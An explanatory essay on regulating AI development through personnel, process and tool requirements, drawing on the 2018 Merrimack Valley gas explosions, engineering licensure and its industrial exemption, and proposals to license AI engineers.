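# Regulating AI developers, their development process or their tools

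## Rules for people, for process and for tools

Safety regulations are binding rules that governments use to reduce harm from dangerous products and activities. A government can restrict who may do certain work, as it does with surgeons. It can also tell organisations which steps to follow and what records to keep, or require everyone to use a particular piece of equipment, technique or test. Researchers and legislators have proposed rules of all three types for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

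Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that answers health questions. A personnel requirement governs who may do the work or approve it. It might make the company wait until a licensed engineer signs off on the chatbot. A process requirement sets out steps that an organisation must follow and document. It might require the company to hold a hazard review, record each way the chatbot could hurt someone and what the company did about it, and keep the file for inspectors. A tool requirement names a tool, technique, test or metric that the company must use. It might require the chatbot to score at least 95% on version 2 of the health ministry's medical safety test.

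Under each rule, someone different judges safety. The engineer may approve the chatbot after whatever checks she thinks sufficient, and she can lose her licence if she judges badly. The hazard review lets the company choose its own staff and tests, so an inspector has to decide whether the company's written reasoning is sound. With the test, the ministry decided in advance what counts as safe. Anyone can check the score, and a company with no engineers and no hazard review can pass.

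### Licences, certificates and registers

Personnel requirements vary widely in strength. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) distinguishes three forms. Under registration, the weakest, practitioners file their names, addresses and qualifications with a government agency before they start work, and sometimes pay a fee or post a bond. Under certification, anyone may do the work, but a government or private body examines those who want proof of their skill. American car mechanics generally work under this system. Under licensing, it is illegal to practise for pay without a licence.

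A mechanic who loses a certificate may lose customers, but an engineer who loses a licence loses the right to do the licensed work. That includes the right to use the engineer's seal, a signed stamp by which a licensed engineer takes personal responsibility for a design. But a licensing law may apply to only part of a profession's work. American states require engineering licences only for certain tasks, and Hur and colleagues note that most engineers in the fields these laws cover never obtain one.

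In AI policy, words like "licence" and "certification" often apply to things other than people. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines proposals to register large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to require a licence to operate them. "Certification" is even broader. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. A "certified" chatbot could therefore be one that passed a test, one whose maker keeps good records, or one whose programmers sat an exam, and only the exam would be a personnel requirement.

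### Making a company plan

The standard account of process rules is Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). It divides an organisation's activity into planning, acting and output, and classifies rules by the stage they target. Technology-based rules prescribe the equipment or steps at the acting stage. Performance-based rules set the result at the output stage. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. The government requires a firm to study its own risks and write its own internal rules, and usually lists elements that every plan must contain.

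Food safety offers a clear example of rules for process. Under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a food processor lists the hazards at each stage of production and finds the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check, plans what to do when a reading is outside the limit, and keeps records. The regulator can read the plan and the records, but the firm chooses the limits and the technology.

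For Coglianese and Lazer, whether a government should hand over so much to firms depends on how cheaply it can measure the harm and how similar the firms are to one another and over time. If measurement is cheap, the government can set the result firms must achieve. If firms are alike and change slowly, it can prescribe a good technology. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in this category because its uses are so varied and the systems change so quickly. They would have companies document what a system is for and how it could fail, follow a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting, and perhaps carry out "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Regulators could inspect the files, and outside auditors could review them.

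Coglianese and Lazer point out a problem with this argument. A regulator that knows too little about an industry to prescribe a technology may also know too little to recognise good management. Inspections can also be limited. In the early years of the food rules, American inspectors visited fish processors once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time that line was not running, so they reviewed paperwork instead.

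Firms also need a reason to plan honestly, and a simple model shows where that reason can fail. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns *M* only after it has planned, so it decides whether to plan using the expected value, E(*M*). Without regulation, it plans if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. If planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a $1 million saving and otherwise yields nothing, E(*M*) is $100,000, and the firm plans if planning costs less than that.

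Now suppose the regulator makes the firm carry out any fix it discovers but leaves planning voluntary. If planning has a 10% chance of uncovering a fix that helps only the public and costs the firm $2 million, E(*M*) falls by $200,000, from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. A chatbot company that must repair every hazard it records is in the same position. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to act must be paired with at least some duty to plan openly. They think firms most often lack the incentive to do either, in which case the regulator has to enforce both.

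A process requirement can build on an existing process standard, which is a published specification of development or management steps that an auditor can check an organisation against. Well-known examples from the International Organization for Standardization are ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO 14001, for environmental management. Companies can adopt such standards voluntarily, and a law or a large customer can make them compulsory.

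### A named test and a required result

Neither a rule that names a test nor a rule that sets a result prescribes the product's design. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, puts both in one category, listing a requirement that an electrical component pass a shock-resistance test beside a limit on sulfur dioxide emissions. This grouping hides a difference that is important for AI. A continuous monitor on a smokestack measures the pollution itself, whereas a chatbot's score on a fixed set of questions is a sample of its behaviour under conditions that someone chose beforehand.

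A pure result rule for the health chatbot might forbid it from giving dangerous advice in more than one in a million conversations. The company would be responsible for everything the chatbot did in use, and could reduce the errors however it liked. The regulator would have to find a way to count them. With the ministry's test, compliance is easy to verify, but the company can aim at a high score rather than at safe advice. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* calls this "teaching to the test", where firms satisfy the letter of a rule at the expense of its purpose. An AI developer can do this literally, by training a model on the test questions.

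Rules that specify results can be loose or tight. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, contrast a duty to keep vegetation beside a railway from becoming a fire hazard with a duty to keep it at least three feet from the track. An inspector can enforce the second with a tape measure, but it is less directly tied to the goal of preventing fires. They also point out that nobody can directly measure performance against rare catastrophes. Regulators must predict it, often with computer models, and if they insist on approving the model, firms lose much of the freedom the rule promised. A rule that at first specified only a result can in this way come to require a particular test.

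Rules about design and rules about results can be hard to tell apart, even for simple products. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, cites a 1988 court case which observed that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark differs little from requiring cars to have lights. The two rules would differ only if someone invented another way to see in the dark.

Tool requirements suit some AI products better than others. Coglianese and Crum think it reasonable to make an AI-assisted car brake pass the same test as any other brake, because it has one job. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of jobs to test. Rules that name a specific tool can also become outdated. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a rule that makes developers use a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well. Once a better dataset exists, the rule keeps developers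 from switching to it.

### Mixed rules

Few regulations are purely of one type. The National Academies observe that a single published rule can contain many commands with different designs, so it is useful to ask what would count as breaking each one.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licences for deploying the most capable AI models, and possibly for developing them. The company developing the model would hold the licence. If the government could withdraw it because the company skipped a risk assessment, the licence would in effect be a process requirement with an unusually heavy penalty. It would become a personnel requirement only if it also controlled which individuals could do or approve the work.

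Process rules often include requirements for people. The American rule on chemical accidents, which Coglianese and Lazer describe, makes firms write operating procedures and train employees in them, with a refresher at least every three years, though this falls far short of requiring a licence. Other laws regulate the people who check the work. Massachusetts requires a state-authorised planner to certify certain firms' plans for reducing toxic chemicals, but the people who run the plant need no such authorisation. However, an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

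A process rule can also contain a narrow technical command. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a law could require a chatbot to give details of a mental health crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves, while a broader duty to manage risk covers dangers that nobody has specified.

### Terms in AI regulation

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though the EU AI Act and American frontier AI laws draw the boundary differently. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

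A safety framework is a developer's written plan for how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and an evaluation suite is a fixed set of them. In an outside audit, an independent body checks whether the developer met a standard or kept its own commitments. A duty to write and follow a safety framework is a process requirement. A duty to run evaluations is also a process requirement if the developer chooses them, but it is a tool requirement if the law specifies the suite.

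### Telling whether a rule worked

Compliance means doing what a rule says, and the outcome is the harm or defect rate that the rule was meant to change. A government can achieve high compliance without changing the outcome. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways for certification to fail, and both apply to rules generally. A certificate may misdescribe what the company does, as when the hazard review exists only on paper, and stricter inspection helps with this. Or the company may meet every criterion but the criteria don't prevent the harm, in which case stricter inspection doesn't help.

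Outcome figures pose a harder problem because nobody observes what would have happened without the rule, which researchers call the counterfactual. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, which draws on a study of 34 outcomes across 24 regulations, describes establishing a credible counterfactual as the most demanding part of judging a past rule. One common method is to compare the regulated group with a similar group that was not subject to the rule.

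Suppose Country A makes hazard reviews compulsory for chatbots and Country B does not. The figures, again invented, are harmful answers per million conversations.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (new rule) | 50 | 35 | −15 |
| Country B (no rule) | 52 | 37 | −15 |

Subtracting Country B's change from Country A's gives −15 − (−15) = 0, so the estimated effect of the rule is zero, even though A's minister can truthfully announce a 30% fall. Perhaps developers released better models in both countries that year.

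The calculation assumes that A would have followed the same trend as B without the rule, which is more believable if their trends were similar for several years beforehand. It also assumes that the rule had no effect in B. If the same companies serve both countries and improved one shared model to satisfy A's inspectors, B benefited too, and the calculation gives zero even though the rule worked. Changes in reporting can also mislead, because a rule that makes companies collect complaints may raise the count while the harm falls.

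Voluntary schemes are also hard to evaluate because the firms that join first may already be the better ones. Cihon and colleagues cite studies that link ISO 14001 certification with better environmental performance, and others in which firms with higher revenues tended to adopt certification in substance because they had the money to meet the criteria. A simple comparison of members with non-members would attribute to certification any differences that existed before the firms joined. Tracking the same firms from before they joined helps, but it doesn't show why they joined when they did.

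Reforms tend to arrive together after a disaster, which makes it hard to tell what effect each one had. The 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Afterward, as Coglianese and Lazer recount, American regulators began looking for new ways to prevent chemical accidents. Congress ordered new worker protections in 1990, the workplace safety agency issued its rule in 1992, and the environmental agency added an overlapping one in 1996. Companies and their insurers also had their own reasons to be more careful. To credit any one of those rules with a later fall in accidents, a researcher would need to compare plants that came under it at different times, or plants it covered with plants it didn't cover.

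## The Merrimack Valley gas explosions and the engineer's seal

On 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts and set off fires and explosions in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, proposed several remedies, including a personnel requirement that licensed engineers approve and seal plans for gas work. The NTSB also published a detailed account of who had planned, reviewed and signed the work in this case, which makes it possible to assess what a seal would have changed.

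### How the network overpressurised

The network dated from the early 1900s. According to the NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), 14 regulator stations reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5, the pressure that household appliances use. Homes on a low-pressure network like this have no regulators of their own, so gas reaches the appliances at the same pressure as in the street main.

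Each station had two regulators in a row, so the second could take over if the first failed. A regulator is a valve that opens when pressure in the main falls and closes when it rises. It senses that pressure through a sensing line, a small pipe connected to the main.

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of the energy company NiSource, was replacing a cast-iron main under South Union Street in Lawrence with a plastic one. It installed the plastic main in 2016 and connected it to the network, but left the sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue regulator station attached to the iron main. This was harmless while gas flowed through both mains, because they were at the same pressure.

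City road-paving restrictions then delayed the project for more than a year. On the day of the accident, a crew half a mile north of the station connected the plastic main to the side streets. Shortly before 4 p.m., they closed the valves on a small bypass pipe between the two mains and cut the pipe, which isolated the iron main.

From then on, the regulators fed gas into the plastic main but sensed the pressure in the iron one. As pressure in the iron main fell, the regulators opened. This raised the pressure in the plastic main, but the readings kept falling, so the regulators opened fully. The backup regulator didn't limit the pressure because its sensing line was also on the iron main. Engineers call this a common mode failure, in which a single event disables both a device and its backup.

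NiSource's monitoring centre in Ohio recorded the jump in pressure at 3:57 p.m., but its staff could not operate the valves remotely. At 4:30 a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard gas rushing through the regulators and shut them off.

By then gas appliances had started fires across the three communities, and several homes had exploded. One explosion brought a chimney down on a parked vehicle and killed the 18-year-old inside. Twenty-two injured people went to hospital, including three firefighters, and seven more firefighters had minor injuries. The accident damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes. Officials asked more than 50,000 people to evacuate, and Columbia Gas cut off 10,894 customers. Most customers in the affected area did not have gas again until mid-December.

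### Who knew about the sensing lines

The crew followed their instructions, but the instructions didn't mention the sensing lines. The field engineer who wrote the instructions had a mechanical engineering degree and about a year's experience when he joined the project. He had not yet worked long enough to take the licensing exam. He relied largely on a digital map that left out sensing lines, although NiSource told investigators that paper records in the Lawrence office showed them.

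Other employees knew that the lines had to move. In October 2016 the construction leader mentioned it in an email to the measurement and regulation department, which maintains the regulators. A contract inspector said in an affidavit that he had discussed it with the construction leader. But nobody wrote a work order. The person who received the email left the company, and by 2018 NiSource had replaced nearly everyone on the project.

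Columbia Gas had a process for catching such omissions, called a constructability review, in which engineering and construction staff go through the plans together. The review form had a signature line for the measurement and regulation department, but the signature was optional and nobody from the department signed. The construction leader who had sent the email signed all three times without objecting.

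After a crew in Kentucky nearly hit a sensing line in 2014, NiSource issued a notice that cutting off a sensing line could cause a "catastrophic event". The notice required staff to consult the regulator department about digging within 25 feet of a station, but the crew on South Union Street was more than 2,000 feet away.

An accident that the NTSB calls nearly identical had happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977. A gas company there isolated an iron main with the sensing lines still attached, and overpressurised more than 750 customers' service lines.

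### Which remedy would have worked?

The remedies cover all three kinds of requirement. The table lists the main ones and what followed in NiSource's network or in the law.

| Remedy | Kind of requirement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed engineer approves and seals plans | Personnel | Massachusetts passed a law in December 2018 |
| All affected departments review plans | Process | NiSource adopted a new company standard |
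| Complete records of the network | Process | NiSource mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs |
| A formal check of what each change could affect, with pressure monitoring and a way to shut off the gas at once | Process | NiSource rewrote its procedures for connecting pipes |
| A safety management system | Process | The state ordered Columbia Gas to adopt one |
| Overpressure protection that no single error can defeat | Tool | NiSource began fitting automatic devices; the NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator to require such protection |

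A safety management system is a company-wide cycle of finding risks, acting on them and checking the results. The NTSB discussed these systems at length but made no formal recommendation about them in this case. NiSource had been building one since 2015, starting in Virginia, but had not yet extended it to Massachusetts when the accident happened.

The protective device is the safeguard most likely to have prevented the explosions. A slam-shut valve closes automatically when pressure gets too high, and a relief valve vents the excess. Either could have protected the homes even if everyone had made the same mistakes, provided it measured the pressure in the live pipe. If the company had connected the device to the iron main, as it did the regulators, the device would have failed too.

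However, the two regulators at Winthrop Avenue already met a federal equipment rule, which required protection that a single incident, "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle", could not disable. The rule's examples were of physical damage to the station, but the crew defeated both regulators without touching either. The NTSB's proposed wording adds operator error. It is a tool requirement in a loose sense, since it calls for a type of equipment but lets the company choose the design.

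Better procedures could also have prevented the accident or made it much smaller. A work order for moving the sensing lines would have remained in effect after the staff changed. A technician posted at Winthrop Avenue could have closed the regulators within minutes rather than half an hour. It is less certain that another signature on the review form would have helped. The field engineer said in an affidavit that after talking to the regulator department about sensing lines, he believed he needed to do nothing more.

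The case for the seal is more complicated, because two licensed engineers, the field engineer's supervisor and the director of field engineering, had already signed off on the project. Neither sealed the plans, since the law didn't require it, and both told investigators they had not checked every step. The director said he gave routine work only a high-level review.

To seal the plan, an engineer would have had to be in "responsible charge" of the work, which means directing it closely enough to answer for it personally. With a licence at stake, the supervisor might have checked the plan in detail and asked how the pressure regulators would sense the pressure once the iron main was out of service. But he might also have sealed it after the same quick review, especially as his map didn't show the regulators' sensing lines.

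In November 2018, the NTSB argued that a full review by all departments, together with a seal, would probably have caught the omission. In its final report, it concluded that a formal risk assessment, which works through each way a system could fail, "would have identified the human error". It made a weaker finding about the seal, that a stamp "would illustrate that the plans had been approved by an accredited professional". It named weak engineering management as the probable cause and inadequate overpressure protection as a contributing factor.

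### The industrial exemption

Becoming a licensed professional engineer in the United States normally requires an accredited four-year degree, four years of supervised experience and passes in two exams. States require a licensed engineer to approve bridges, dams and the structure of buildings. But many have an industrial exemption, which is a law that frees companies from having a licensed engineer oversee their design work, as Boykin defines it in writing for the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). States also exempt engineers who work for governments or under a licensed engineer who takes responsibility for them.

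The exemption goes back to the origins of licensing. According to Hur and colleagues, Wyoming passed the first engineering licence law in 1907 because untrained water speculators were calling themselves engineers. Professional associations then campaigned for licensing elsewhere. Employers mostly opposed strict rules but would accept licensing if they could keep using unlicensed staff for most tasks.

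The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the public service law and the education law* (2021) reprints the state's existing licensing exemptions. One covers a manufacturer's employees when they work on its own products. Another covers a utility's employees when they work on lines whose safety a public commission already supervises. The reasoning is that a licence helps a homeowner, who can't easily judge an engineer's skill. A utility can judge its own staff, and the state inspects the utility.

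The Merrimack Valley explosions are evidence against relying on that reasoning alone. Columbia Gas misjudged how much supervision a junior engineer needed. The state pipeline regulator had scored 97.5% in its 2017 federal audit and had fined the company $75,000 for an earlier overpressurisation in Taunton, Massachusetts.

### What the states changed

Massachusetts acted within two months of the NTSB's first recommendation. Its law, which took effect on 31 December 2018, requires a professional engineer's stamp on plans for gas work that "could pose a material risk to public safety", according to ACEC/MA, the state's association of engineering companies. The law left the state's utility regulator to decide which work met that description. The regulator named a few complex jobs in January 2019 and proposed a longer list that October, but did not issue its final order until almost three years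 after the law (Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities, 2021).

NiSource also had to decide which work needed an engineer's seal. It told the NTSB that sealing every routine connection would cause delays, so it limited the requirement to complex projects, including work that needs a temporary bypass and new mains with more than two connections. The South Union Street job would have needed a seal under this rule.

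Gas companies objected to making the licence the test of competence. The APGA (2019), the association of publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that knowledgeable people should approve drawings but denied that a licence was the only way to verify their knowledge. The American Gas Association's *Skills and Experience for Effectively Designing Natural Gas Systems* (2019) argued that licensing covers general subjects such as fluid mechanics and is no substitute for experience with gas networks. It proposed letting people without a licence approve critical plans if they had an engineering degree and four years of gas experience, or ten years of gas design experience without a degree.

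The objection has some force, since no general exam covers where a particular company put its sensing lines. But the alternative criteria wouldn't have changed who approved the South Union Street plans. The supervisor who approved them had a licence and more than 20 years in the company's engineering department, but Columbia Gas did not require him to examine the work closely.

The industry also wanted the rule to cover less work. In *AGA Submits Comments on Massachusetts Straw Proposal for Requiring PE Design Approvals*, the American Gas Association opposed the state's list of 14 activities as too broad and asked that companies be allowed to propose their own definitions of complex work.

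In October 2019 the NTSB (2019) wrote to the governors of 31 states, asking them to end their states' exemptions for gas projects and to reply within 90 days. It later corrected the number of states with an exemption to 34. Boykin had counted only 16 states that exempted public utilities, so even specialists disagreed about how common the exemption was.

At least one of the 31 states, Virginia, changed its law. The new law, described in NSPE's *Old Dominion Enacts Law on PEs and Pipeline Safety* (2020), took effect in January 2021. It keeps the exemption for low-risk work but requires a licensed engineer to be in responsible charge of any gas project that poses a material risk to the public. The gas industry accepted the wording. Illinois and Maine began considering their responses, according to NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020). In New York, a similar bill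 passed the Senate in February 2021 but died in the Assembly the following January, according to Plural Policy's *S 544* (2021).

Congress also compromised when it considered a pipeline safety bill named after Leonel Rondon, the teenager who died in Lawrence. NSPE objected to an exemption in the wider bill, but congressional staff said the exemption was needed to win support from both parties. By 2023 the federal pipeline regulator was proposing mostly process requirements under the resulting law. The Northeast Gas Association (2023) describes them as updates to companies' risk programmes, emergency plans and operating manuals.

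Accident counts are a poor way to tell whether the new seal laws work. The NTSB lists seven overpressurisation accidents it investigated nationwide between 1969 and 1992, or about 0.3 a year. A state with a fiftieth of the national risk would expect about 0.06 in a decade, so ten years without one would be normal with or without a seal. Massachusetts also got new maps, procedures and shut-off devices at about the same time. A better test would count the dangerous omissions that engineers find before sealing plans and compare that with the number found in ordinary company reviews.

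The seal also can't prevent some gas accidents. In September 2019, with the Massachusetts law already in force, another major leak forced hundreds of people in Lawrence from their homes. ENR (2019) reported that the state found someone had punctured a main during a routine check before road paving. A stamp on construction plans probably wouldn't have prevented the leak.

### Does licensing improve quality?

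At the NTSB's hearing, its head of pipeline investigations complained that every state requires a licence to cut hair, while 31 let people design gas systems without one (CBS News, *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions*, 2019). This is a good point about consistency, but it assumes that licences make work safer. Licensing has spread widely enough to test that assumption. Hur and colleagues report that state licensing laws covered about 4.5% of American workers in the 1950s, and that by 2008 about 29% held a licence from some level of government.

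Engineering offers a weak test because few engineers need a licence. In 2012, 31% of civil engineers held one, compared with 9% of electrical and industrial engineers. The figure for civil engineers was 44% in 1995, but that number comes from a different source, so part of the fall may be due to a difference in measurement. Software engineers are even further from a general licensing requirement. Their licensing exam closed in 2019 because too few people took it.

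Hur and colleagues studied how licensing affects engineers' pay and hours. In their model, a stricter exam reduces the number of engineers, *n*, and so raises the price of their work, *p*:

*p* = *b* + (1 − *b*)(2*c* + *a*) / (*an* + 2*c* + *a*)

Here *a* measures how quickly the price falls as engineers supply more work, while *b* and *c* describe how burdensome they find the work. With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.05, a stricter exam that cuts the number of engineers from 20 to 10 raises the price from 0.27 to 0.33. Each remaining engineer works more, but total work falls by about 8%. That could reduce safety if the lost work includes design reviews.

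When unlicensed engineers can do most of the same work, *n* stays large and the price stays close to the competitive level. The industrial exemption creates roughly this situation, and Hur and colleagues found only small effects on pay and hours in data from 2001 to 2012. They caution that the effects look smaller because they measured whether state law covered an engineer's field, rather than whether the individual had a licence. The study does not show whether licensed engineers produce safer designs.

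Evidence on whether licensing improves quality in other occupations is mostly discouraging. Economists often cite a 2015 White House review, which reportedly found that stricter licensing went with higher quality in only 2 of 12 studies. But comparing strict rules with lenient ones doesn't show what would happen without licensing. If a basic exam already excludes the most dangerous practitioners, making it harder may add little, even though abolishing it would do harm.

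Midwifery is the best-known exception. The economist D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied the midwife licensing laws that American states and cities introduced between 1900 and 1940. They compared places that adopted laws at different times and estimated that licensing reduced maternal mortality by around 7%.

Licensing may have done more for midwifery because so much depended on what one person knew. Infection was a leading cause of death in childbirth, and cleanliness could prevent many cases. An examiner could check that a midwife understood this before she attended births, often in homes where no employer or inspector would see her work. Deaths were also common enough that even a modest improvement would be visible in the records.

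At Columbia Gas, by contrast, several people already knew enough to prevent the accident, but the work order didn't include what they knew, and a licensing exam could not have corrected that omission.

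## Licensing software engineers, and the proposal to license AI engineers

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. The exam ended in 2019 because hardly anyone took it. A law professor, a group of computer scientists and an engineers' society now propose licensing people who build AI systems. The reasons so few software engineers sought the earlier licence are relevant to these proposals.

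### The Texas licence and the national exam

At first Texas licensed software engineers on experience alone. Applicants supplied nine references and needed 16 years of engineering experience, 12 years with an accredited degree, or six with a doctorate, according to *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*, a blog post by the British software company Black Marble. Texas closed this route in 2006, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). For the next seven years, applicants had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering.

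The argument for licensing was about safety. *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (Parnas, 2002) pointed out that software had become a critical part of medical devices, factories, buildings and aircraft. Engineers also used software to design other products, so a programming error could make those products unsafe too.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, disagreed. It considered licensing "premature" and unlikely to make software more reliable, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022). One of its arguments, as summarised in a student project at Stanford University (2010), was that software projects differ so much that no licence could guarantee the knowledge each of them needs, so licensing would give the public a false sense of security. For example, someone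 who passed a general exam might know nothing about the timing problems that can make a heart monitor fail.

But the ACM did not rule out licensing forever. Its council titled its published view *Not Now, Not Like This*. It also set up a task force on engineers who write safety-critical software. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, the task force's chairs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, considered separately whether licensing would be practical and whether it would protect the public.

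Supporters thought the main obstacle was the lack of an exam. A 2011 presentation, *Safe and Secure Software Systems and the Role Professional Licensure*, called an exam "the only missing item" on the path to a licence. NSPE, the Texas licensing board and two bodies linked to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) developed the exam, and the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered it in 2013.

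Only 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings, or about 16 a year. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its board voted to discontinue this one after April 2019. NSPE compared the exams that NCEES offered once a year:

| Exam | First-time candidates, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
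| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

Naval architecture is a tiny profession beside software, yet its exam had more than three times as many candidates.

### Why so few people took it

The industrial exemption made a software licence unnecessary for most programmers, but it can't explain why the software exam drew so many fewer candidates than exams in other exempt fields. Hadley notes that Texas had broad exemptions and did little to enforce the licence, so a programmer working on an employer's own product could usually ignore it. Many chemical engineers also work for manufacturers, yet their exam had 21 times as many candidates.

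Candidates also had to pass a general exam, the Fundamentals of Engineering, before they could take the software one. Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, writes that many competent software engineers have backgrounds that don't prepare them for the general exam. This must have kept some people out. But Tim Miller, the director of exam services at NCEES, told NSPE that there had been much discussion of how few people with software engineering degrees, who should have been the best prepared, were taking the general exam.

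Collins advises software engineers who can pass the general exam to take the computer engineering exam instead. The figure of 81 candidates therefore undercounts the programmers who wanted a licence, though there is no evidence that the true number was large.

The lack of an agreed body of knowledge explains the ACM's opposition better than it explains why so few people sat the exam. The organisations behind the exam agreed on enough material to write it, and people who need a licence to earn a living will sit an exam even if they think it is badly designed.

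The most convincing explanation is that neither employers nor the state required the Texas licence, so in practice it worked like a voluntary certificate. Miller said that if licensing boards don't regulate a profession, "it's tough to get people to take the exam."

Canada also had difficulty deciding which work to regulate. According to *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023), every province and territory reserves the title "software engineer". But they don't control the work uniformly, and the national body for engineering regulators has had trouble separating software engineering from ordinary software development.

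Hadley says this history "paints a bleak picture" of licensing for AI developers. It is strong evidence that few programmers will seek a licence they don't need, but weak evidence about compulsory licensing, because no state made most programmers get a licence. We also can't tell from it whether licensed programmers write safer software, since 81 exam candidates are far too few to affect the industry's defect rate.

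### Sharma's proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants a mandatory licence for AI engineers. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) blames harmful AI largely on bad engineering decisions. Her first example is the rush in 2020 to build AI tools for Covid-19. A review of 731 systems for diagnosing patients or predicting their illness found five that performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. Some developers had built, tested and deployed their tools within four weeks.

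The proposal to license AI engineers would start with education. Many universities already offer AI degrees with similar courses, but few require students to study safety, security or ethics. Engineers would have to train at accredited universities, and their degrees would include those subjects.

An engineer would then need a licence to build commercial AI products. US states issue engineering licences, but Sharma prefers a single federal board made up of engineers and members of the public. The board would set the entry requirements and decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not need a licence, just as a scientist who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

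Licensed engineers would have to follow detailed practice guidelines. Sharma would model these on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. To produce it, thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, drafting criteria, testing them in the field and inviting public comment. She finds existing AI standards "threadbare" in comparison.

A disciplinary board would enforce the guidelines. If an engineer failed to check training data for privacy violations, for instance, a colleague or a member of the public could complain. The board could order more training, impose a fine, restrict the engineer to certain work, or suspend or revoke the licence.

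People harmed by an AI system could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never been the engineer's customer. For example, if the police bought a face-recognition system and arrested someone because of a faulty match, that person could sue the engineer. Sharma argues that courts won't treat AI engineers as professionals for this purpose until a licensing law exists.

Malpractice law would also protect engineers. A jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a whole industry is careless, but in a malpractice case it must judge the defendant by what competent members of the profession customarily do. Other experts testify about that custom. An engineer who followed a respectable minority view would have a defence.

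Sharma expects licensing to give engineers more power inside companies. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would force the doctor to give negligent care, and an engineer could similarly refuse to skip safety checks to meet a deadline. She writes that Meta could not force its engineers to publish a highly capable model for anyone to download if the profession prohibited it. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a financial reason not to press engineers into risky decisions. Engineers would also keep their licences if they left to start a rival company.

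Sharma's case for licensing rests mainly on the history of other professions, especially medicine. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons kept using instruments they had dropped. Medicine later became much safer, but licensing arrived along with longer degrees, entrance exams and the new science of bacteriology, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from licensing.

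### Narrower versions

NSPE, which represents licensed engineers, would decide who needs a licence by how dangerous the system is. It holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as professional engineers. This would leave out people who build a film recommendation system but could include the operators of an AI system at a water plant, who might not count as engineers under Sharma's plan. NSPE, which helped create the software exam that failed, has an interest in the outcome because its members already hold the kind of licence it wants to extend.

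NiFhaolain and colleagues, computer scientists at University College Dublin, propose licensing only the people who approve AI systems, whom they call "AI Architects". Most programmers could work without a licence. A law would protect the title and reserve certain tasks for those who hold it, such as checking datasets, signing off on a system at set stages of development and explaining its decisions to the people it affects.

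NiFhaolain and colleagues looked at the 229 regulated professions in Ireland to see which carry similar duties. The law requires 69 of them to have insurance against claims by people they harm, and all 69 affect people's health, safety or rights. They argue that AI's builders should be regulated in the same way because AI can affect all three. They suggest that governments first require an AI Architect on the systems they buy, then compare the harm from projects with and without one. This comparison could provide the evidence on outcomes that is missing for software engineers.

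| | Sharma | NSPE | NiFhaolain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Engineers who build commercial AI products | People who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI that directly affects public safety | People who approve AI systems |
| Who decides which work it covers | A federal licensing board | Not specified | A new regulatory body set up by law |
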